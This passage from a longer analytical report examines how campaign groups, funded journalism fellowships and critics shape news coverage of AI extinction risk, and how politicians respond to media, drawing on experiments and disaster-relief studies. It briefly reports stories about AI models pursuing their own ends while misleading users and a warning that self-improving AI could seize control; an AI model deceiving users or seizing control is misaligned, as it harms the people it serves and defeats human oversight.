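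### Campaign groups

Campaigners can give journalists a nearly finished story. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety supplied a one-sentence statement about extinction, a list of famous signatories and a release date. The Washington Post covered the statement the same day in *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts* (Verma, 2023). This is good evidence that a supplier changed coverage, because the statement was the news and the story would not have run that Tuesday without it. The coverage also gave the center standing, and the center displays the article on its website. Campaigners who show lawmakers their press cuttings use status conferral in the same way.

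But the value of the center's sentence lay mainly in its signatures, including those of executives whom reporters already treated as authorities. The sentence contained no new argument. Campaign groups may therefore influence the press most when people with more standing endorse their statements.

By 2026, campaigners had methods that relied less on newsrooms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Ladish, who launched the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that the field now had plenty of research on AI risk but lacked people who could explain it. He appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about superhuman AI, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube. The wider campaign also sponsored material on social media. Other campaigners brief politicians directly. Ishual (2026), who has given more than 200 briefings to Canadian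 lawmakers for ControlAI, describes this approach in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* Newspapers may then report on concern that campaigners created without them.

Some groups try to teach reporters about AI before they have a story to pitch. *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes a day-long workshop in Washington for journalists and editors on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the workshop with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. A reporter who attends such a workshop may leave with a better understanding of the technical argument and a better idea of which experts to call. Learning which experts to call could have the longer-lasting effect, because reporters tend to go back to sources they know.

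### Reporters on a funder's payroll

The Tarbell Center is better known for its fellowships, which pay journalists, most of them early in their careers, to cover AI for several months inside a news organisation. Bloomberg, TIME, NBC News, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have taken part. The newsroom gets a reporter without paying a salary, which matters in a shrinking industry, and Tarbell's backers get more reporting on a subject they consider urgent.

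Some of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's backers worry that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the center names Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The Examiner connects all three to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many people in the movement regard AI as a threat to human survival. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists donors with no obvious stake in the debate, such as family foundations.

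*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by the news site Semafor, describes a dispute that the arrangement led to in 2025. NBC had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofit groups that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately that a Tarbell fellow had written the story and that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC added a note disclosing the connection. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the center never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and that OpenAI should have addressed the findings instead of trying to discredit the reporting. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows.

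The Examiner read the 2025 fellows' stories to try to show that the money had affected coverage, and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The other topics it lists are deepfakes, cheating, data security, bigotry, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that could encourage self-harm. Few of these have much to do with extinction. The closest are stories about AI models that pursue their own ends while misleading users. The list looks a lot like the ordinary AI news that Allaham and colleagues counted. The Examiner did not publish a count or compare the fellows with other reporters on the same desks, so its review cannot show that the money changed what anyone wrote.

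Even if newsrooms keep their editorial independence, a donor can get more stories about AI by paying for more reporters on the subject. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. Tarbell's intake grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The fellowships have very likely increased the amount of AI coverage, but their effect on its framing or seriousness is much less certain. Tani thought that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should still think twice about reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

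Someone may also be supplying journalists with the criticism of Tarbell. Tani noticed that the Examiner's article appeared at about the time Semafor began asking questions, and wrote that critics of effective altruism had increasingly singled out the center. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) repeated the charge in the Examiner that September, this time presenting Anthropic's allies as the hidden influence.

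### Hype, belief or a sound warning

Many critics think reporters have been passing on advertising. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry imposed. In France, Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, describes the coverage of September 2026 as a failure of journalism that delighted the industry. Bode gives the most detailed list of motives. He argues that talk of doom makes software sound more capable than it is, makes it easier to pass laws that protect large companies, distances executives from their bad decisions, and distracts the public from other harms. He says news outlets get clicks without having to challenge the rich and powerful.

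Bode's best evidence is that outlets gave Coxon's warning enormous space although it came without proof. But Bode wrongly describes the warning as a claim that software has become sentient and is about to kill everyone. According to The Daily Wire, Coxon warned in the Fox News interview that without a slowdown, self-improving AI might be able to seize control of the world before 2030. That forecast may be wrong, but it does not require AI to be conscious.

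Coxon had written that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product, because a technology that could end civilisation can surely handle office email. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Serazio accepts that the risk may be real, but says the warnings are part of the pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be.

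That makes the charge hard to test. No evidence about intentions could count against it, and the proposed motives conflict. Serazio says fear helps companies attract the money they need to keep building. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that companies may want a slowdown because they are spending money too fast. If the hidden motive for a warning can be either raising money or saving it, almost any warning will look like marketing.

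Some evidence does bear on particular motives. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies apparently do not think that fear sells chatbots to the public, although it might still impress investors. Political spending is awkward for the idea that AI companies use fear to obtain protective laws. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to a political network that opposes most regulation and argues that it entrenches the biggest companies. The same network wants a single federal law to override state laws, however, and a large company might find that convenient. (Gage took the spending figures from a tracker run by Transformer, which is Tarbell's own publication.)

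*The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) makes a different complaint, that reporters give a platform to a movement whose beliefs they do not know. Torres calls the movement TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism and effective altruism. By this account, the founders of the AI companies wanted to replace humanity with "posthumans" who would colonise the universe, and profit became important only later. Torres says that even a superintelligence that did what such people wanted would therefore end the human species. Torres lists seven questions that any journalist on the subject should be able to answer, starting with what the acronym means. The article also names recent New York Times pieces that featured the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

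Torres's account deserves to be taken seriously because Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and knows many of its leading figures. But it is limited because it describes what Torres believed at the time, and people can fear extinction without wanting posthumans. Reporters should still tell readers what a source hopes to build as well as what the source fears. Knowing this background doesn't necessarily lead a journalist to stop covering the risk. Shakeel Hashim, one of the few reporters whom Torres credits with understanding the movement, has argued for more coverage of AGI.

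Hashim makes the opposite complaint, that the press dismissed a sound warning. *The media reckons with AGI*, his prediction for 2025, compares AI with climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that humans were warming the planet, and by Hashim's account, journalists then spent decades setting doubters against the scientific consensus. He urged them not to treat AGI as a fringe concern in the same way. Hashim has also edited Transformer, so his argument comes from inside the network that the Examiner attacked.

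Climate scientists had temperature records and came to agree, while AI researchers still disagree about whether extinction is likely, which weakens the comparison. Quoting both sides is easier to defend when experts are divided. Hashim's claim that reporters neglected the subject has better support, because existential risk took up little of the coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* instead describes a flood of doomsday stories in 2023, including a TIME cover that read "The End of Humanity". It adds that strict AI bills followed shortly afterwards, but this does not show that the stories caused the bills.

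Both complaints can be right about different years, since reporters who judge an argument by the speaker's standing may first ignore it and later print it unexamined. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, wrote that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers", as one would expect if reporters had checked who was worried but not why.

### Telling a reporter's judgement from a supplier's

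Journalists also have their own opinions. In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, the writer Max Read said that journalists find it hard to trust the technology industry, partly because AI threatens their livelihoods and earlier waves of technology had already damaged their profession. A reporter with this distrust might dismiss a warning as hype, perhaps wrongly, even if no critic had suggested it.

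One sign of independent judgement is that the reporter found something the supplier had not provided, such as a document, a calculation, or an expert who disagrees for a stated reason. The NBC story about legal threats did well by this standard, since OpenAI complained about the reporter's salary and did not dispute the facts. The Axios report on Amodei's job forecast did badly, at least according to its critic.

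The warnings a newsroom turns down would be a better sign of who is choosing the news. If an outlet runs every warning that a company or campaign group sends, the supplier is choosing, but if it runs one in twenty and can explain why, its editors are. Researchers can't learn this from published articles, so they would need the pitches and press releases that reporters received. Timing could be a rough substitute. Campaigners are probably driving coverage that appears only on the days they release statements, while a newsroom that keeps investigating between those days is pursuing the subject independently.

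The Tarbell fellowships would allow a more exact test. A researcher could measure how often and how soberly each host newsroom wrote about catastrophic AI risk before, during and after a fellow's placement, and compare it with similar newsrooms that had no fellow to account for changes that would have happened anyway. If the coverage fell back once the fellow left, the funder had only paid for some extra articles. If the permanent staff kept writing about the risk, the fellowship had changed what the newsroom considered serious, and the later stories would reflect the newsroom's own judgement, though a donor had helped to form it.

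## Why politicians respond to news coverage

Suppose a respected newspaper reports a scientist's warning that AI could escape human control. Few politicians will find the article by chance. Many parties send their members a press review every day, and aides decide what else to pass on. British MPs typically have three to five aides, according to García Martínez, and many spend most of their time on constituents' problems. For the article to have an effect, somebody in the office has to notice it, the politician has to read past the headline, and somebody has to think of a use for it.

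### What politicians learn and what they want

Sevenans models how a single politician responds to news, including what the politician learned from it and why they reacted. Some politicians learn nothing because staff, lobbyists or officials have already told them everything in the article. Sevenans imagines an MP who introduces a bill after a newspaper reports fraud in health care. If the MP first learned of the fraud from the newspaper and acted because the report upset voters, the newspaper was crucial. It mattered much less if the MP had known for years from a contact inside a health organisation and only used the report as a good moment to speed up a planned bill. An MP whom campaigners had briefed on AI a month before a newspaper article would be more like the second MP, even though the public record would show an article followed by a speech.

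Sevenans lists five motives for reacting. The simplest is that politicians want to solve problems and learn about them from the news. This motive is weak when an article describes a danger but no remedy, as many articles about extinction do.

Politicians also use the news as a guide to public opinion. Some think the press reflects voters' concerns and others think it shapes them, but both groups have a reason to pay attention. García Martínez relied on this motive when bringing press cuttings to meetings, along with a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI. In the poll, 79 percent of the British public supported creating an AI regulator, and 87 percent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

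Parties also use news to attack each other. They react most to stories about issues that voters already associate with them, especially when the stories blame an opponent. Extinction risk from AI is hard to use this way, because voters don't associate it with any particular party and there is not yet a visible failure to blame on a government.

Reacting to the news can bring publicity too. Big stories run for several days, so a politician who comments on one has a good chance of appearing in the next day's coverage. Finally, politicians want their proposals to succeed, and colleagues more readily support a proposal about something already in the news.

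One politician can have several of these motives at once. An MP who asks a minister about extinction may be worried about it, may think that voters are worried, or may want publicity. The number of parliamentary questions is therefore a poor measure of how worried politicians are, even if news coverage caused every question.

### Reacting to what others might think

Presumed influence means that politicians react to coverage because they believe it will sway others. It is part of every motive on Sevenans's list except problem-solving. A politician who considers the extinction warning nonsense may still respond to it, because voters have read it and will expect an answer. The coverage doesn't need to have changed any voter's mind, as long as the politician thinks it has.

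In *The influence of presumed media influence in politics* (2008), Cohen, Tsfati and Sheafer asked 56 members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, how powerful they thought the media were. They also asked 20 parliamentary reporters to rank the members by how keen each was on coverage, and used official records of each member's parliamentary activity and a count of their appearances in the news. Members who thought the media were more powerful tried harder to get coverage. Those who tried harder appeared in the news more and were more active in parliament.

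Using the reporters' rankings was sensible, since few politicians would describe themselves as publicity seekers. But the study cannot establish whether members believed in the power of news before they were often in it or came to believe in it as a result. Energetic politicians might also do more of everything. Another limitation is that Cohen and colleagues measured general activity, so their results don't show that members took up the particular issues the press was covering.

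Politicians say that the media are powerful. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011) describes a survey in which Belgian MPs placed the mass media among the main forces that set the political agenda, competing with the prime minister and the parties. Helfer (2016), in *Media Effects on Politicians*, asked Swiss MPs to rank five sources of inspiration for their own work in parliament. They ranked the media near the bottom on average, although 26 percent ranked them first or second. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, but the answers are what one would expect if politicians thought that the news mostly influenced other politicians.

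### Experiments on politicians

Experiments can separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the events it reports, but they are rare because politicians are busy and few agree to take part.

In an early experiment, *Media and agenda setting* (1983), Cook, Tyler and colleagues studied how a real news report affected the public, interest group leaders and government policy makers. The report changed how important the public and the policy makers thought the issue was, but Cook and colleagues concluded that the change in public opinion did not lead to the policy changes that followed. Sevenans cites their work as evidence that an apparent reaction to the news sometimes results from politicians and journalists having worked together beforehand. Coverage can therefore change officials' priorities while policy changes for another reason.

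In *How Mass Media Attract Political Elites' Attention*, Sevenans tested whether politicians pay more attention to information simply because it is in the news. In 2015, 410 members of parliament, ministers and party leaders in Belgium, Canada and Israel completed a survey. They read short invented items, each with a subject line and a source, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to look at the full text. Three of the items, on housing, education and gender diversity, were randomly shown to each politician as either a newspaper article or a personal email. Both versions had the same subject line, which named an expert body, such as a university, so that neither would seem more credible. Twelve other items made the comparison harder to notice.

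Politicians scored the newspaper version 0.59 points higher. The average rose from 6.03 to 6.57 in Belgium, by 0.85 in Canada, and only from 5.86 to 5.90 in Israel, though the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The effect did not vary with age or between politicians in government and opposition. The topic mattered more than the channel, since the item on gender diversity scored well below the other two whichever channel it came through.

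These results suggest that a lawmaker would pay slightly less attention to a campaigner's email about extinction than to a newspaper article with the same headline. This fits presumed influence, because the information was identical and only the newspaper version was public. But Sevenans could not rule out the effect of other differences between a newspaper and an email. For example, an editor has already judged the article worth printing, and a busy person may treat an email as one more request. The experiment also measured only whether politicians wanted to look at the information, not whether they would act on it.

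Helfer's experiment came closer to measuring action. In June 2014, 50 German-speaking members of the Swiss lower house each read four short invented news reports. After each one, they rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take parliamentary action because of it, such as asking a question. Helfer varied several features of the reports at once, including whether they carried the logo of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a quality newspaper, or the tabloid Der Blick.

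| Feature of the report | Change in willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Bad news instead of good news | +1.02 |
| An issue that voters associate with the politician's party | +0.43 |
| Quality newspaper instead of tabloid | +0.41 |
| The newspaper's own research instead of government information | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Parliament held responsible | +0.12 (not significant) |

The average answer was only 2.52, so most politicians leaned towards doing nothing, even though the question was hypothetical and saying yes committed them to nothing. The preference for bad news came mainly from newer members. Long-serving members reacted about equally to rising and falling unemployment.

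The newspaper result is the best experimental support for the idea that respectable coverage matters. The reports were equally sober under both logos, so the extra 0.41 points came from the outlet's standing, roughly as status conferral predicts. The experiment did not test the effect of mockery, because Der Blick's version contained no jokes.

The result also didn't clearly replicate in the Netherlands. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020), in *Why politicians react to media coverage*, ran the experiment with 30 Dutch MPs and compared them with the 50 Swiss ones. Bad news again made MPs more willing to act, but the Dutch MPs did not clearly distinguish between the quality newspaper NRC Handelsblad and the popular De Telegraaf. Helfer and Van Aelst note that the Dutch public trusts the two papers almost equally, with scores of 6.66 and 5.88, while the Swiss papers scored 6.92 and 4.86. If they are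 right, an outlet's respectability helps only where politicians see a large gap between it and the alternatives. The sample of 30 may also have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

Dutch MPs did care about whether they could use the story. Members of the committee that dealt with the issue scored 3.44, compared with 2.38 for other MPs. Opposition MPs scored 3.06 and government MPs 2.12. Helfer and Van Aelst describe a similar 2016 finding by Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping that politicians follow all the most prominent stories but intend to act only on those that suit their interests and are easy to use in their parliamentary work.

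Extinction risk is very bad news, which is an advantage by these standards, but it fits the others poorly. It belongs to no party, few legislators specialise in AI, and it has no special connection to any constituency. (Sevenans suspects that Canadian MPs gave all the items lower scores because each MP represents a small district and the items were about national issues.) Many politicians could read a serious article about extinction with interest and still leave the issue to somebody else.

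### The cost of raising a mocked topic

Fear of looking ridiculous can keep politicians from reacting to the news. The belief that it matters whether journalists take AI risk seriously depends more on this fear than on the motives above, which are reasons to react.

According to this argument, politicians need colleagues, reporters and voters to think they have good judgement. If the press treats a topic as a joke, a politician who raises it may be ridiculed too. Most politicians expect this, so they keep quiet even if they are worried in private. Each of them then notices that the others are silent and concludes that nobody sensible is worried. A sober article in a respected newspaper makes it less risky to speak, because a politician can cite it instead of seeming to be alone in having a strange idea. The article can have this effect without containing new information or convincing anyone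 that the risk is real, as long as politicians come to believe that others won't laugh at them.

This is presumed influence in reverse, because politicians hold back based on what they think coverage has done to other people's opinions. It is plausible that they would, given what they believe about the media's power. Maurer and Arendt's *A blessing or a double-edged sword* cites research from Western Europe in which MPs were convinced that the media had an enormous influence on the careers of leading politicians. Politicians who want colleagues to support a proposal would also have reason to avoid a mocked topic.

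But the desire for publicity can outweigh the fear of ridicule. An obscure backbencher may gain more from being the only person to raise a strange subject than from joining the many who comment on hospital waiting times. Ridicule should do the most harm to ministers and party leaders, who have the most standing to lose, and less to members of the House of Lords, who don't face voters. Respectable coverage also makes the subject easier to raise, but no harder to dismiss. During the debate over the September 2026 warnings, for example, a senior House Democrat dismissed the more extreme predictions.

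Politicians may also stay silent about AI risk because they haven't heard the argument, don't have time for it, or don't know what to propose. If ridicule is the main obstacle, lawmakers would probably admit in private that they are worried but refuse to say so in public, whereas if they lack time, they would probably be friendly and interested but do nothing.

### What people who brief lawmakers report

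*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online conversation between Akash Wasil and hath, is the best American account of such meetings. Wasil, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He had expected some of them to laugh and say that extinction sounded like science fiction, but they were open-minded and keen to have someone explain the basics, such as what a large language model is. Some used science fiction to express their own concern, saying they were already quite worried about AI like Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

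Hardly any of the staffers planned to do anything. Many were glad that someone else was working on the problem but did not expect their member of Congress to do the same. About one in ten offices said their member was very interested and was considering legislation. Wasil counted about four staffers who both cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. This fits better with a lack of time being the obstacle, and Wasil noted that staffers have around 100 other priorities.

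Ridicule may have been a problem before these meetings. They took place after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI a major news story, so attitudes may already have changed. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement partway through the meetings, and Wasil began citing it in them. Comparing the meetings before and after the statement might have given a rough idea of its effect, but Wasil does not report such a comparison.

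Wasil also made the subject easy to accept. The meetings were about "global security risks", and loss of control was usually one item in a longer list of dangers, so a staffer inclined to laugh at superintelligence may never have had reason to. Staffers' reactions are also hard to judge because, as Wasil says, they are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell one that the meeting had been a waste of time. A commenter who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 was harsher, saying that many offices hire staff for their skill at pretending to listen and that the least powerful members of Congress are the easiest to meet.

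In a reply under the conversation, a commenter who appears to be Wasil says that before GPT-4, many people in AI governance believed they would look "weird/crazy" if they talked to policymakers about extinction. The commenter adds that it is unclear how true this was. Wasil had asked 10 to 20 people in the field for advice before going to Washington, and the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

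This suggests that mockery could have kept politicians silent in a different way. Journalists' jokes may have discouraged the people who could have explained the risk, so politicians never had to decide whether to risk embarrassment. Serious coverage would then matter because it gave advocates the confidence to ask for meetings. Political interest would follow serious articles under either explanation, but in this one it would mostly have been advocates who feared ridicule.

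García Martínez tested lawmakers more directly by asking at least 70 parliamentarians to sign a statement about extinction. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three signed, so the people who had predicted that nobody would must have overestimated the political risk of signing, at least by 2024 and 2025. That risk may always have been low, or two years of serious coverage may have reduced it. A shared statement is also safer than a solo speech because any ridicule is shared by everyone who signed.

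García Martínez clearly thought respectability mattered, but didn't rely mainly on newspapers for it. A policy adviser who simply says that AI could cause extinction has to prove it on the spot, so García Martínez began with the 2023 statement and handed over the list of signatories. Some parliamentarians remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. Nobody can say how much the press cuttings contributed, because the same meetings included both the cuttings and the list.

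The objections García Martínez describes are mostly not about embarrassment. One staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Some people suspected that technology executives were exaggerating to attract investment, and others thought governments that couldn't control social media had no hope of controlling AI. But lawmakers who feared being laughed at might not admit it to a visitor. García Martínez also found that they were reluctant to speak about an argument they couldn't repeat in their own words. That is also a fear of losing face, but a clear explanation would relieve it more than a respectful headline would.

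ControlAI has since taken its campaign to the United States, where it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. It asks them to support a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. It has not said how many took a public position, so its American results can't be compared with the British ones. It has also helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials, which gives politicians a sign of public concern that doesn't depend on the press.

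These are all advocates' accounts, and none has a comparison group. Wasil and ControlAI met people who had agreed to see them, and politicians who found the subject absurd could have ignored the invitation. Advocates also have a reason to describe their work as successful. A better test would choose offices at random, give them all the same briefing and request, and include press cuttings in only half the meetings. A field experiment on American state legislators used random assignment, but it varied the content of emails about AI policy, not press coverage of the subject.

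### Testing tone directly

Cook and colleagues, Sevenans, and Helfer and Van Aelst did not randomly vary whether politicians saw serious or mocking coverage. The claim that mockery keeps politicians silent is therefore based on a plausible argument and on recollections, and the closest experimental evidence is about a newspaper's logo.

Researchers could use Helfer's method to fill the gap by showing politicians the same warning in the same newspaper, written soberly for some and as a joke for others. They would then need to ask the politicians in confidence how worried they were, and ask separately whether they would raise the matter in parliament. If ridicule makes the subject embarrassing to raise, the joke should make politicians less willing to speak without changing how worried they are. If it reduced both worry and willingness to speak, politicians would be treating the tone as evidence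 about the risk. If it reduced neither, the amount of coverage would probably matter more than its seriousness. The study would need more than Helfer's 50 politicians, because a sample that small would often miss an effect of less than half a point on the seven-point scale.

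## How far news coverage changes what politicians do

Experiments like Helfer's record what politicians say they would do after reading a report. Studies of what they have actually done give conflicting results. Walgrave and Van Aelst reviewed 19 studies of the press and politicians' priorities, all covering periods outside election campaigns. Almost half found that the press had a strong influence, while four found a considerable influence, three a weak one, and four hardly any.

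Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what the researchers measured. Everyone who found a strong influence had studied symbolic action, such as what American presidents said in speeches and press releases. Researchers who studied laws or spending found much less influence. David Pritchard and Dan Berkowitz, who studied crime coverage in the United States between 1950 and 1980, concluded that the press could change what officials said about crime but not where they put resources. Jack Walker studied three safety laws in the US Senate and found that New York Times coverage had followed the legislation instead of prompting it.

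The pattern suggests that the kind of action explains the difference, but 19 studies are too few to prove it. The studies also covered different issues and outlets, and most were American. If the pattern holds for AI, more stories about extinction should lead to more speeches and questions about it, but rarely to a law.

Walgrave and Van Aelst also expected the reaction to depend on who is reacting. An opposition member of parliament can ask a question within days, without needing anyone's agreement. A coalition government reacts slowly because all its parties have to accept its position, but its reaction is more likely to be a policy. Only a strong president can often act both quickly and substantially.

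### When coverage should matter most

Walgrave and Van Aelst listed conditions under which news coverage should influence politicians more. Few studies of politicians had compared one issue with another, so several of the conditions come from research on voters, and most are hypotheses. For extinction risk from AI, some of the conditions predict more influence and others predict less.

| Condition | Why it should help | Extinction risk from AI |
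|---|---|---|
| The issue is new | Politicians have no settled position and are looking for information | Helps, but less each year |
| People cannot observe it directly | The news is their main source | Helps with voters, less with politicians |
| The news is negative | People expect politicians to solve problems | Helps |
| Outlets agree | Politicians get one message and cannot wait for it to pass | Hurts, because outlets disagree about whether the danger is real |
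| The reporting is clear and points to a solution | Politicians know what to respond to | Hurts, because experts disagree about both the odds and the remedy |
| One institution is clearly responsible | It cannot leave the problem to others | Hurts, because responsibility is spread across companies, ministries and countries |

Agreement between outlets is the hardest condition to meet. The German researcher Christiane Eilders argued that outlets have to cover the same issue, frame it in a similar way and keep covering it. Walgrave and Van Aelst thought this rarely happened unless the press could portray an event as a crisis. The closure of a big factory is easier to portray this way than a general rise in unemployment, because it happens in one place on one day. A warning about extinction is more like the rise in unemployment. The press could portray an accident or a hack by an AI system as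 a crisis, but politicians might then respond to that event and ignore the risk of extinction.

The condition about clear reporting conflicts with the seriousness norm. A careful journalist who takes extinction seriously will write that AI "could" escape control, give a range of estimates and quote a scientist who doubts them. By Walgrave and Van Aelst's account, such a hedged story, with no obvious solution, influences politicians less. The kind of article that makes the risk respectable may therefore prompt less political action than a cruder article that names a culprit and a remedy.

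Researchers also disagree about how much it matters whether people can observe a problem directly. In Canada, Stuart Soroka found that the press influenced the political agenda most on the environment, which people rarely experience directly. But Vliegenthart and Walgrave (2010), in *When the media matter for politics*, doubted that this distinction was as useful for politicians, who have other ways to learn about the world. They suggested that members of parliament would react more to news about divisive issues and about matters that political institutions produce, such as defence. If so, they would react less to news about the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody favours extinction and the danger would come mainly from companies.

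Vliegenthart and Walgrave studied how the press influenced questions in the Belgian parliament from 1993 to 2000. They found a considerable influence, which grew over the period. It depended most on a party's size, whether the party was in government, whether it was associated with the issue, and what the government was working on. The same article about human extinction from AI might therefore have very different effects in two parliaments.

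During election campaigns, parties send newsrooms many press releases and stage events for them to cover, and journalists mostly follow the parties' lead. By one count, parties generated almost 85 percent of campaign stories in Australia. A scientist who warned about AI risk in the last weeks of a campaign would probably need a candidate to take up the warning for it to get much coverage.

### What the Olympics revealed about disaster relief

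None of this shows whether coverage causes the reaction. The best evidence that it can comes from a study of American aid after natural disasters abroad, *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007), which tested whether television coverage made a disaster more likely to receive aid. Simply comparing disasters that were on television with those that weren't would be misleading, because a terrible earthquake attracts both cameras and aid, and officials who have already decided to help may alert reporters.

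Eisensee and Strömberg used other news to isolate the effect of coverage, because it changes how much coverage a disaster gets without changing how much help people need. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

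Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19 percent of them, and the evening news on the main American networks covered about 10 percent. To measure competing news, they recorded whether the Olympic Games were on in the days after each disaster. They also calculated "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial, the top three stories took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

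"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" estimated how competing news affected disaster coverage and relief by comparing disasters of the same type and controlling for country, year and month.

| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three stories | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Olympic Games | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points |

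Dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage gives the effect of coverage. If busy news keeps four disasters in a hundred off television and three in a hundred lose relief, losing coverage lowered a disaster's chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The unrounded figures for news pressure give 74 points, and the figures for the Olympics give 110, which is impossible. Either the Olympics estimate is imprecise or the Games also reduced relief in some other way. Using both measures and allowing for the number of people killed and affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The standard error was 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as about 20.

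The method assumes that competing news is unrelated to how much help a disaster's victims need, and that it reduces relief only by pushing the disaster out of the news. The first assumption is plausible, since the timing of the Olympics doesn't depend on when earthquakes happen. Eisensee and Strömberg also found no significant relationship between competing news and the number of people killed or affected.

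The second part is more doubtful, because a scandal or a war might distract officials as well as television producers. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore removed the four most political Olympics, those of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and the effect of the Games on relief stayed the same. They also removed the third of each year's disasters that had the highest news pressure. The estimated effect of coverage changed little, although the smaller sample made it less certain. Officials are unlikely to declare more disasters just because other news is slow, so this is good evidence that the coverage mattered. The study can't separate the effect of television from that of newspapers, however, because a big story crowds out disasters in both.

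The 68-point figure applies only to disasters on the edge of being newsworthy, which producers would cover on a quiet day and drop on a busy one. Averaged over all disasters, the effect was probably no more than 16 points. Coverage made a difference when officials might have either granted or refused relief. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received relief whatever the networks did, and many small floods would not have received it even with coverage.

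Eisensee and Strömberg therefore found that news can change what governments do as well as what politicians say, which is an important exception to the pattern in the 2006 review. But the decision they studied was easy. The office already had a budget and procedures, one ambassador could declare a disaster, and until 2002 the declaration released at most $25,000 before officials considered anything more. A law that limits the most powerful AI systems needs a majority, and rich companies may oppose it. The closest equivalent for AI would be a small decision by someone with the authority to make it, such as a committee chair choosing the subject of next month's hearing or an official adding a test to an existing safety programme.

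### Why relief is easier to prompt than prevention

News coverage also depends on the type of disaster. The networks covered about 30 percent of the earthquakes and volcanic disasters in the study, but less than 5 percent of the epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in a much larger collection of 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received a lot of attention abroad, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures received less. If droughts get less coverage because they develop slowly, a catastrophe that hasn't begun is likely to get even less.

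Coverage of a disaster also creates more pressure for relief than for preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* compared disasters, government spending and election results in the United States. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. A president can expect some credit for sending help after a televised flood, but may have left office by the time a flood wall is needed.

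Every policy against human extinction has to be preparedness, because there would be no survivors to help. This is a strong reason to doubt that news about extinction risk would have the same effect as news about an earthquake. A smaller AI disaster could have visible victims and prompt a quick response, closer to disaster relief, but that response might not make extinction less likely.

News can also influence politicians by making it harder to do something unpopular. In *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024) examined 666 votes in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents the more money they had received from groups that opposed their constituents' position. This link was stronger when events such as natural disasters distracted the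 press from politics.

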